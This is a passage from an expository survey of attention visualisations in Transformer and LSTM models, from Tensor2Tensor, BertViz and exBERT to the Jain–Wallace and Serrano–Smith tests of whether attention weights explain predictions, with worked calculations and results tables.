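Using two sentences makes this stronger evidence than a single heatmap, because a head that always linked "it" to the first noun would fail on the second sentence. The pair also shows that the network had begun to distinguish the two cases before the pictured layer, though the post doesn't discuss this. Only the last word differs between the sentences, so in the first encoder layer the vectors at "it", "animal" and "street" are the same in both. The scores between them are therefore the same, and so is the ratio of the weight on "animal" to the weight on "street". If that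 ratio changes in a later layer, as it does in the pictured head, earlier layers must already have carried information about "tired" or "wide" to at least one of the three positions.

### The Tensor2Tensor viewer

Google's Tensor2Tensor, a library of models and datasets, included an interactive version of Jones's drawings. In *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation*, Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues (2018) say that this version can display the attention distributions of each layer and head, and they repeat the 2017 claim about interpretability almost word for word.

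Google's *Welcome to the Tensor2Tensor Colab* (2018) is a notebook, a web page with code that the reader can run and edit. It loads an English-to-German translation model and includes the "tired" sentence, which users can replace. They can also pick a layer and a type of attention from menus. The recorded output is a correct German translation, except that the final clause, "weil es zu müde war", appears twice. "Es" is the correct pronoun for "Tier" (animal), but a model that always translated "it" as "es" would have produced the same pronoun. The notebook doesn't include the "wide" sentence, which would be a better test because its translation needs "sie" for "Straße" (street).

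Its code also changes the weights before drawing them. For each pair of words, it divides each head's weight by the total across all heads. A line then represents a head's share of the attention between two words, which can be very different from the attention weight. Suppose one head gives "animal" a weight of 0.04 and the other seven give it 0.001 each. The total is 0.047, so that head's share is 0.85. If the same head gives "street" a weight of 0.40 and the others give it 0.20 each, the total is 1.80 and its share is 0.22. The line to "animal" would be much bolder, although the head gave "street" ten times as much weight. A comment in the code mentions normalization, but a learner who just runs the cells has no reason to suspect that the weights have been changed.

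### The pronoun example as a learner meets it

Many people first encountered the example in Jay Alammar's blog post *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018). Alammar says at the start that the post will "oversimplify things a bit". The post lists translations into ten languages and courses at Stanford, Harvard and MIT that use it, and later versions refer readers to an expanded chapter in a book.

Alammar first presents the encoder as a stack of boxes, each containing a self-attention layer and a feed-forward network. He then quotes the "tired" sentence and asks what "it" refers to, a question that is simple for a person but harder for an algorithm. He explains that self-attention allows the model to associate "it" with "animal". A drawing shows the sentence in two columns, with lines from "it" to the other words, the strongest of which lead to "The" and "animal". According to the caption, part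 of the attention mechanism "was focusing on 'The Animal'" and incorporated some of its representation into the encoding of "it".

The post then explains the calculation in six steps, from the queries, keys and values to the weighted sum, and introduces heads. It shows the sentence again with two heads in different colours, one giving most weight to "the animal" and the other to "tired". The last drawing adds the remaining heads, with lines from "it" to words all over the sentence, and Alammar comments that "things can be harder to interpret".

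A reader who stops at the first drawing could come away with any of the following beliefs.

| Belief | What the drawing supports |
| --- | --- |
| In the last encoder layer, this head gave "The" and "animal" the largest weights when it processed "it" | The drawing shows this directly, if its lines represent attention weights |
| The new vector for "it" contains something from the position of "animal" | This follows from the calculation, but the amount depends on the value vector |
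| What the head retrieved there was the meaning of the word "animal" | Probably in part, but five earlier layers had already changed that vector |
| The model worked out at this point what "it" refers to | The drawing cannot show this, because earlier layers may have done the work |
| This link determined how the model translated "it" | Nobody can tell without changing the weight and translating the sentence again |

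The order of the post encourages the last two beliefs. Readers already know what "it" refers to. Alammar presents working this out as the problem the algorithm has to solve, and the next picture shows a thick line to the right answer. The post also leaves out the "wide" sentence. With only one example sentence, a head that linked every "it" to the subject would produce the same drawing.

Alammar deserves credit for qualifying the captions with "part of" the attention mechanism and "in a sense", and for including a crowded last drawing that gives a fair impression of what most attention pictures look like. The post also explains the residual connections and mentions the feed-forward network several times. But Alammar is mistaken in writing that the word being processed will clearly have the highest softmax score. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a word's query may match another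 word's key better than its own, as it does in the pronoun drawing.

### BertViz

In April 2019, Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center adapted Jones's viewer to BERT and to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that processes text from left to right. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) describes three views, all of which use text supplied by the user.

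The head view keeps the coloured lines. Users choose a layer and one or more heads, and they can limit the picture to a single word or, in BERT, to lines from one sentence to another. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid with one row per layer, and users can click a thumbnail to enlarge it. The neuron view shows how a selected word's attention weights are calculated, displaying the query, each key, their element-by-element products, the dot products and the final weights.

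Vig uses the neuron view to examine a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance. The query vectors are almost the same for every word except the first, so the weights barely depend on the text's content. A few of the 64 numbers in each vector account for most of the decline. This picture comes closer to an explanation than the others in this section because it shows how the weights are produced. However, it explains only the weights. None of the three views includes the value vectors, which Vig wanted to add later.

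The example that reveals the most about a model's behaviour again involves pronouns. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", GPT-2 continued as if "She" were the nurse, and with "He" it continued as if "He" were the doctor. Vig found a head that appears to link pronouns to nouns, in which "She" gives a large weight to "nurse", while "He" gives more to "doctor". As with the animal and the street, changing one word changes both the weights and the output. Vig concludes that the model may encode gender bias, which the continuations suggest even without a heatmap. The head may be where the bias arises, but testing this would require altering its attention weights and generating the text again. BertViz could not do that, and Vig listed it as future work.

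Vig's claims grew more cautious between April and June 2019. In the April paper, Vig says that attention can help interpret a model's "decisions", and that the doctor and nurse example suggests the model is "heavily influenced" by perceived gender. The second paper, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (June 2019), drops the claim about gender's influence and says only that attention can help interpret "a model". It adds that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions, citing Jain and Wallace's paper from February of that year.

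The current *BertViz* documentation has a section headed "Attention as 'explanation'?", which warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction directly. For users who want to know how the input affects the output, it suggests tools that compute saliency.

### exBERT

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, October 2019) addresses a different weakness of the pictures, which is that a line to a word doesn't show what the vector at that word contains. Hoover and her colleagues warn that people who interpret attention patterns without understanding the vectors behind them can reach "faulty interpretations". Their tool therefore combines the lines with a search. When a user selects a word, the tool finds the 50 most similar hidden states in a collection of grammatically labeled sentences (*The Wizard of Oz* in the demonstration) and summarizes the labels of the matches in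 charts. Users can also change the layer, switch heads on and off, hide a word from the model, and search by the output of chosen heads.

Hoover and colleagues demonstrate exBERT on the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her ..." They hide the word "escape" and track how BERT represents the missing word at each layer. At layer 1, the closest matches are mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Verbs start to appear at layer 5 and dominate from layer 6, and the model's final predictions include "see", "hear" and "breathe".

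They then looked for the heads that connect the hidden verb to its direct object, "din". When they searched with all 12 heads of layer 5 together, 18 of the 50 matches had their largest weight on a direct object, but no single head was responsible. A search with the six heads that put the most weight on "din" mostly found objects of prepositions. A pair of heads did better, although it sometimes confused direct objects with determiners, and one of the pair was not among the six. Someone who wanted a clear picture would have chosen a head from the six and probably labelled it the direct-object head.

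The case rests on one sentence, and similarity to labelled examples does not prove that the model uses the information. But in this case, a reader who relied on the strongest lines would misidentify the heads that produce the pattern.

### Choosing a head to show

A calculation shows how much the choice can matter. The "tired" sentence has 11 words. If every head put its largest weight on a random word, the chance that at least one of the eight heads in a layer would put it on "animal" is 1 − (10/11)⁸, or 53%. Across all 48 encoder heads, the chance is 99%. Uszkoreit's pair of sentences is a harder test, because the same head has to put its largest weight on "animal" in one and "street" in the other. The chance that at least one head would do this at random is 6% in one layer and 33% in the whole encoder.

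These numbers show that the strength of the evidence from one well-chosen head depends on how many heads somebody looked through, and neither the 2017 paper nor the blog posts report that count. We can't use the numbers to estimate how likely it is that the published pictures are accidents, because trained heads do not behave at random. The model may also perform as well without the chosen head, since Hoover and colleagues cite work in which a Transformer kept its performance after researchers removed some of its heads.

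A single heatmap can at best suggest what an attention head usually does, and testing that claim requires measurements over a large body of text. Some visualizations show every head at once. Using one of these, the model view, Vig noticed that many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first word, and suggested that a head does this when the text lacks the linguistic property the head responds to. *AttentionViz* (2023) also puts all 144 heads of a 12-layer model on one screen, and plots queries and keys in the same space so that patterns do not depend on a single sentence. In 2019, Vig and Belinkov combined pictures of individual sentences with measurements over a large body of text, and found that GPT-2's attention favours different parts of speech at different depths.

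Neither approach helps with the feed-forward network. It handles each position separately, so it has no weights between words to draw as lines. Its 2,048 intermediate numbers aren't labeled with words either, so a reader would first have to find out what makes each one large or small. Teaching diagrams usually draw the network as a plain box. A learner who sees this box next to detailed pictures of attention may well conclude that attention is the important part, even though the network holds two thirds of the layer's learned numbers.

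Some later tools show other parts of the model. *VisBERT* (van Aken and Löser, 2020) plots the hidden states after each layer of BERT, which include the effects of both attention and the feed-forward network. Alammar's *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* shows saliency scores for the input and the activity of individual neurons.

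## February 2019: Jain and Wallace test attention weights as explanations

Attention visualizations usually suggest that the words with large weights are responsible for the output. In 2016 Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University quote that line at the start of "Attention is not Explanation", released in February 2019. They cite several other papers with similar claims, including the image-captioning paper by Xu and colleagues, and admit in a footnote that one of them had made a similar one himself. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the claim.

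Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with measures of feature importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They argued that if a very different set of weights gives the same prediction, its heatmap is as plausible an explanation as the original one.

### The models and tasks

Most of the experiments use a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, as the encoder of the 2014 translation network did. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question the calculation is

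prediction = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ))

where hᵢ is the hidden state of word i, αᵢ is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing else happens between the weights and the answer, so this is about as favourable a setting for reading a heatmap as one could ask for. Jain and Wallace report results for additive scoring and say that scaled dot-product scoring gave comparable ones.

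Seven of the tasks are binary classification. In five of them, the models classify the sentiment of single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and of IMDB film reviews, detect tweets that mention an adverse drug reaction, and separate hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) and business news from world news. In the other two, they use hospital discharge summaries of around 2,000 words to predict whether a patient has diabetes, or whether a patient's anemia is chronic or acute.

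For question answering, the models fill in a missing name using a CNN news article or answer questions about short artificial stories from the bAbI dataset. In the inference task, SNLI, they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In both tasks, the query comes from the question or the sentence being judged, and the models attend to the other text.

Jain and Wallace also trained versions with simpler encoders. One of these, the averaging encoder, processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain no information about neighbouring words. It classified texts about as well as the LSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

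### Comparing two rankings

To compare attention with feature importance, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by both and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It considers every possible pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. In the earlier example with three positions, attention ranked them 1, 2, 3, while the gradient multiplied by the vector ranked them 2, 3, 1. Of the three pairs, only positions 2 and 3 are in the same order in both rankings, so τ = (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. A tau of 0.40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

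Jain and Wallace compute their gradient measure from the network's input, where each word is a long list with a 1 in its own place and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. They take the derivative of the output with respect to that 1 and ignore the sign. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the gradient at the word's vector multiplied by the vector itself. The measure is therefore closer to what Bastings and Filippova call saliency than to plain sensitivity, although Jain and Wallace describe it in terms of gradients.

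Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients because they wanted to know how much the output would change if a word changed slightly but kept the attention shown in the heatmap. This method suits that question, but it leaves out a word's effect on how much attention other words receive. The leave-one-out measure includes that effect.

The table gives the average tau for some of the datasets, with a separate figure for each predicted class where the paper reports one.

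| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
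| bAbI, two facts needed | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

With the LSTM, attention and importance agreed somewhat on most datasets and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than 60% of SST sentences, even though the average tau was about the same for both. IMDB reviews are longer and so have more pairs of words, which makes even a weak correlation unlikely to be chance.

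These figures come from the preprint. In the version in the June 2019 NAACL proceedings, the LSTM figures are 0.34 and 0.36 for SST and 0.07 and 0.21 for 20 Newsgroups. The averaging encoder's figures are 0.61 and 0.60 for SST and 0.79 and 0.75 for 20 Newsgroups. The figure for the two-fact bAbI task drops from 0.17 to −0.02. The overall pattern is the same, but small differences between datasets probably don't mean much.

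The two importance measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. According to the proceedings version, the difference in tau was about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This doesn't make either measure a gold standard. *Order in the Court* (2021), a later comparison of explanation methods, has the subtitle "Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement".

### Why the averaging encoder agrees better

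Some simple algebra accounts for much of the gap between the encoders. When hidden states don't mix, a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor, as in the earlier three-position example. Deleting word i from a classifier's input moves the average by

αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (average − hᵢ)

which also grows with αᵢ. Both measures of importance contain the attention weight, so they are bound to agree with it fairly well. They don't agree perfectly, because the word's own vector matters too.

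The contrast with the LSTM therefore suggests that contextualization breaks much of the link between a weight and the word it is labeled with. It doesn't show that the weights misstate the importance of the hidden states. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested that question in June by erasing individual weights.

Jain and Wallace thought that insights into an architecture as simple as the averaging encoder were "arguably not terribly useful". This seems too dismissive for classification, since the encoder performed comparably. Someone who needs a text classifier with a readable heatmap could use it.

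### The ranking of unimportant words

Kendall's tau gives every pair of words the same influence. But most words in a long text have tiny attention weights, and people reading a heatmap have little reason to care which of two nearly blank cells is darker. Suppose attention and gradients rank the top three words of a 19-word sentence identically but rank the other 16 at random. Of the 171 pairs, the 51 that include a top-three word are in the same order in both rankings. The other 120 cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 51/171, or 0.30. In a 179-word review, perfect agreement about the top ten words, with the rest ranked at random, would give an expected tau of only 0.11.

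Jain and Wallace acknowledged that "irrelevant features may be contributing noise" to tau. They doubted that this explained their results, because the averaging encoder had much higher correlations on the same texts. The algebra above weakens that reply, because a small attention weight in the averaging encoder also makes the gradient small, so even unimportant words tend to rank in a similar order by both measures. The encoder's high correlations therefore don't show that noise is harmless in the LSTM's results.

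In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) call tau misleading for this reason and instead use Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the numbers, so the largest have more influence. Their LSTM, which reads in only one direction, had an average correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. On paraphrase detection, the correlation was only 0.19.

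Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, kept Kendall's tau but ranked only the top words. They replaced softmax with a function that can set weights to zero, and compared only the words with non-zero weights. With additive scoring, average tau rose to between 0.72 and 0.91 on SST and IMDB, though it varied a lot from text to text. With scaled dot-product scoring, it stayed close to zero for one class of SST sentences. Restricting ordinary softmax attention to its top words helped little, and average tau between additive attention and gradients was 0.31 to 0.42.

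Noise in the tail hides some agreement, but it probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement in the softmax models that Jain and Wallace tested. Their result is best read as evidence against using attention weights to rank all the words of a text.

### Shuffling the weights

The other property, that different weights should change the prediction, calls for an intervention. Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states, randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words, and ran the final layer again. They did this 100 times for each text. After every shuffle they measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance:

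TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − p₁′| + |p₂ − p₂′| + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible answers before the shuffle, and p₁′, p₂′ and so on are the probabilities after it. With two possible answers, this is just the difference in the probability of either one. A change from 0.80 to 0.75 gives a TVD of 0.05. They then took the median of the 100 changes.

In many cases, shuffling the weights made very little difference. The paper's main example is a 51-word film review that complains "what a waste of time". The model gives it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The word "waste" stands out in the heatmap, which seems to explain the score very well, but shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

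The CNN questions were an exception. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out that randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the model's predictions considerably more on this task. The model has to pick one name out of an article, so it matters more where the information comes from.

### Searching for a different heatmap

A random shuffle is unlikely to find the most misleading heatmap, so Jain and Wallace also searched for one directly. For each text they looked for k new attention distributions, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that differ as much as possible from the original distribution α̂ and also from one another:

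maximize Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(prediction with α⁽ⁱ⁾, original prediction) ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, which let them search by gradient descent. They kept the hidden states and the final layer fixed.

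Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two distributions a and b with their average m:

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ bᵢ ln(bᵢ/mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention distributions is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when no word has weight in both. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives a divergence of 0.37.

For many texts, the search found attention distributions whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either heatmap as the explanation would be misleading.

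The label may again be part of the problem. "Was" appears twice in the review, both times before "waste", and the LSTM also reads from right to left, so the hidden state at "was" could contain information about "waste of time". If so, the second heatmap would mean that the same evidence is available at both positions, not that the model can call a review negative because of the word "was".

A large JSD does not always mean a different explanation, either. In one of the printed bAbI examples, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the alternative weights in the question-answering examples select another occurrence of the correct word. JSD treats the two occurrences of "garden" as separate positions, but both heatmaps point to the same answer.

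A large JSD is also easy to reach when the original weights are spread over many words. If 179 words have equal weights, moving all the weight to any one of them gives a JSD of 0.68. Jain and Wallace plotted JSD against each text's largest attention weight to check whether strongly peaked distributions are harder to replace. They found only a weak trend in that direction. Every dataset had many texts with one large weight for which a quite different distribution gave effectively the same output.

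The Diabetes task was the clearest exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, the search usually could not move the weights far without changing the prediction. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction. This makes sense if the evidence for diabetes is in a few places in a long summary, while the absence of evidence looks much the same everywhere.

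### Why the prediction barely moves

The final layer is simple enough to show how all this can happen. Because it multiplies the averaged hidden state by θ, one can just as well give each hidden state its own score, sᵢ = θ · hᵢ, and average the scores:

prediction = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

The weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so if each hidden state alone would yield nearly the same prediction, any weighting will too.

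This example shortens the film review to three words and uses invented scores. It compares a case where all three hidden states encode the negative verdict with one where only the hidden state for "waste" does.

| Case | Scores at "waste", "was", "movie" | Prediction with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Prediction with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict in every hidden state | −4.8, −4.6, −4.4 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
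| Verdict only at "waste" | −6, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 0.354 |

The two original heatmaps are identical, and the predictions are nearly so. Moving the weight to "was" changes almost nothing in the first case but removes most of the evidence in the second. A positive Diabetes prediction probably resembles the second case.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are using conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text. Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, which lowered it by at least 70% while accuracy stayed within about 8% of the original. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' predictions significantly, whereas on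 several datasets it had made little difference to the ordinary LSTM's predictions.

This is good evidence that similar hidden states are one cause of the effect, but conicity alone cannot predict when it will occur. The ordinary LSTM had a higher conicity on Diabetes, Jain and Wallace's exception, than on Yelp reviews (0.61 versus 0.53). Two hidden states can point in roughly the same direction and still get different scores if their components along θ differ.

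A prediction can also stay the same because changes in the weights cancel out. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Putting all the weight on the middle one gives an average score of 0 and a prediction of 0.5. Splitting the weight equally between the outer two also gives 0.5, even though the JSD between the two distributions is at its maximum. The weights still matter, because moving everything to the first position would raise the prediction to 0.88. A search can find combinations that cancel out like this, while a random shuffle usually won't. The shuffling result is therefore better evidence that a model's predictions don't depend on its attention weights, and the search is better evidence that its heatmap is not unique.

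Confident predictions also make the search easier. The film review's original prediction was 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows anything from 0 to 0.02. Any average score below about −3.9 gives a prediction in that range, even a score of −10, which would mean far stronger evidence. For a prediction of 0.5, the same tolerance allows the average score to move by only 0.04 in either direction.

### What follows for other heatmaps

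The preprint and the proceedings version draw slightly different conclusions from the search. The preprint says that if other weights leave the output unchanged, it is hard to argue that the original ones provide a meaningful explanation. The proceedings version says that they do not provide a unique explanation, and adds that the findings apply when the encoder is a recurrent network. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because showing that a model could have reached its answer with other weights doesn't show how it used the weights it had.

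Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation test convincing, but in August 2019 they objected that the altered weights did not come from a trained model. A 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, takes the result to mean that several attention patterns can "implement the same computation". This goes a little too far. Jain and Wallace showed only that the final answers were nearly equal for a given text, and the averaged vectors behind those answers may have been quite different.

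Jain and Wallace acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of attention and left out tasks in which the model writes a sequence of words, such as translation. They explain that interpretability is more often a concern in classification, and that researchers do not typically emphasize it in translation. That may be true of research, but the 2014 matrix, its interactive version in Distill and the sentence about the tired animal are all teaching figures from translation models.

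Translation may behave differently because a translation model has to produce a particular word at each step. It can't rely on general information that every hidden state shares, as a sentiment classifier often can. Neely and Schouten cite experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which translation and question answering depended more on attention than single-text classification did.

Large language models, with their many layers and heads, differ even more from the models Jain and Wallace tested. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the 2019 studies mostly covered encoder models used for classification. To study the same question in models that generate text, it shifts their attention and checks whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

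## June 2019: Serrano and Smith erase attention weights

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with the importance of individual words when a recurrent encoder had mixed information from those words. The weights might still correctly rank the resulting vectors by importance. Serrano and Smith (2019) examined this narrower possibility in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

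Serrano and Smith read a heatmap as a ranking in which items with larger weights should matter more to the output. They call this the lowest standard of interpretability that one might expect attention to meet. The items are the vectors that enter the attention layer, whether or not they still resemble the words that label them.

### Erasing and rescaling

Serrano and Smith start with a trained model and its attention weights for a text. They set the weights of one or more items to zero, divide the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to one again, and run the final layer on the new weighted average of the hidden states. The hidden states themselves don't change, whereas the leave-one-out method can change all of them.

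Without rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. But rescaling also increases the other weights, which become ten times as large if the erased item had a weight of 0.9. The test therefore shows whether the model can reach the same answer without the item, not exactly how much the item contributed to the original answer.

Serrano and Smith measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predicted class probabilities before and after erasure. They also checked whether the most probable class changed, which they call a decision flip. Neither measure uses the correct label, since a wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation.

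Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. The models sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, or predict the rating of a review from IMDB (ten classes), Amazon or Yelp (five each). Three of the designs are hierarchical, with one attention layer that averages the words of each sentence and another that averages the sentences. The other three are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. In each group, one design has a recurrent encoder, one has a convolutional encoder that mixes an item only with its two neighbours on either side, and one has no encoder. Serrano and Smith erased weights only in the final attention layer, so they removed sentences from the hierarchical models and words from the flat ones.

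### Removing a single item

In their first experiment, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the largest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item changed the class probabilities more in the vast majority of texts. Where it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights and similar effects. These results support the heatmap, but even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference between their effects was often close to zero.

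The table gives the decision flips for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of the test texts.

| Dataset | Both removals flip the decision | Only the top sentence does | Only the random sentence does | Neither does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

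When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the top sentence, which did so about three times as often as the other removal on Amazon and nearly nine times as often on IMDB. Still, in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because the texts average only 4 to 16 sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. For example, a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

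If so, the last column can't be read as a failure rate for attention, because no ranking can pick out a decisive sentence in a text that doesn't have one. A fair score would compare attention with the share of texts in which some single removal flips the decision. The 2019 paper doesn't report that share, but its results give a lower bound. Ranking items by the product of attention weight and gradient put a decisive item on top more often than attention alone in all 24 models. For the hierarchical recurrent model on Yelp, Serrano and Smith report flips that add up to 14.0% for the product's top sentence and 10.4% for attention's.

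Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, supply the missing comparison for a different model, a small Transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the word with the most attention changed the model's answer in 34% of the sentence pairs, and deleting a random word did so in 5% to 6%. About 55% of the pairs had at least one word whose deletion changed the answer, so deleting the word with the most attention produced 61% of the possible changes. Choosing the word by the product of attention and gradient produced 72%.

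### Removing items in order

Erasing one item at a time cannot show how a decision depends on several items together. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of each ranking down until the decision changed. If a ranking is good, erasing a small set of its top items should be enough to change the decision.

Ideally, one would compare this set with the smallest set that flips the decision, but finding that set could mean trying every combination, and an IMDB review of average length (395 words) has about 10¹¹⁹ combinations. Serrano and Smith instead compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. Whenever another ranking flips the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking has not found the smallest set.

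The final layer is linear and followed by softmax, so one can write out the gradient for item i:

gradient = p × (sᵢ − average score)

Here p is the probability of the predicted class, and sᵢ is the score that the item's hidden state adds to that class per unit of weight. The average score is the mean of that hidden state's scores for all the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The gradient thus measures how strongly a hidden state favours the predicted class over the alternatives, which the attention weight does not measure.

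An invented review with five sentences and two possible classes shows how the rankings can differ. "Support" is how much a sentence's hidden state favours the predicted class over the other one. With two classes, ranking sentences by support gives the same order as ranking them by gradient. The model keeps its decision as long as the products of attention weight and support for the remaining sentences add up to more than zero.

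| Sentence | Attention weight | Support | Weight × support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −6 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.40, and the decision flips when the total falls below zero. In order of attention, flipping it takes three removals, because sentences 1 and 2 have large weights but provide little evidence about the class. The gradient order takes two, starting with sentence 5, which strongly supports the class but has almost no weight. The product order takes only one, the removal of sentence 3.

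In the models with encoders, removing weights in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them at random, but in many cases it needed far more removals than either gradient-based ranking. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

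The gradient was better at choosing sets of items, but not always at choosing the first one. In 14 of the 24 models, its top item flipped the decision less often than attention's top item did. A word that, like sentence 5 in the example, has strong support but a tiny weight would have this effect.

The comparison also somewhat favours the gradient rankings, because they depend on the predicted class, whereas attention weights are the same for every class. A reader could reasonably call Sentence 4 important because it is strong evidence against the model's decision, but removing it can only strengthen that decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance as influence towards any class. Their definition suits someone who wants to know why the model chose this class over another.

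### How the encoder spreads the evidence

In many models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a very large share of the items before the decision changed, whichever ranking they used. In several of their plots, the median or even the lower quartile of that share is at or very near 1, which means that for at least half the texts the decision did not change until almost nothing was left. When a single remaining item still gave the same class, they replaced it with a vector of zeros. They excluded texts for which even this changed nothing, so decisions across the full set of texts were, if anything, harder to change than the plots suggest.

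They suspected that recurrent encoders were copying the evidence from a few informative words into the hidden states of many others, and they checked this using the designs with other encoders. In flat models, decisions flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder, which can pass information only two words in either direction. The difference was smaller in hierarchical models, as expected, because an Amazon review averages 4.3 sentences, so two neighbours on either side cover most of it.

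Serrano and Smith had to remove a much smaller share of items to flip the decisions of models without an encoder. Attention also ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better, although the product of the two was still often the most efficient. The ranking result matters more for heatmaps, because an early flip doesn't prove that a ranking is good. Random removal usually flipped these models sooner too, so their decisions were more fragile. The models were also less accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points in the flat designs.

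The effect of removing only the top word varies by dataset. These are the percentages of texts in which removing it flipped a flat model's decision, calculated from Serrano and Smith's appendix.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| IMDB | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Yelp | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |

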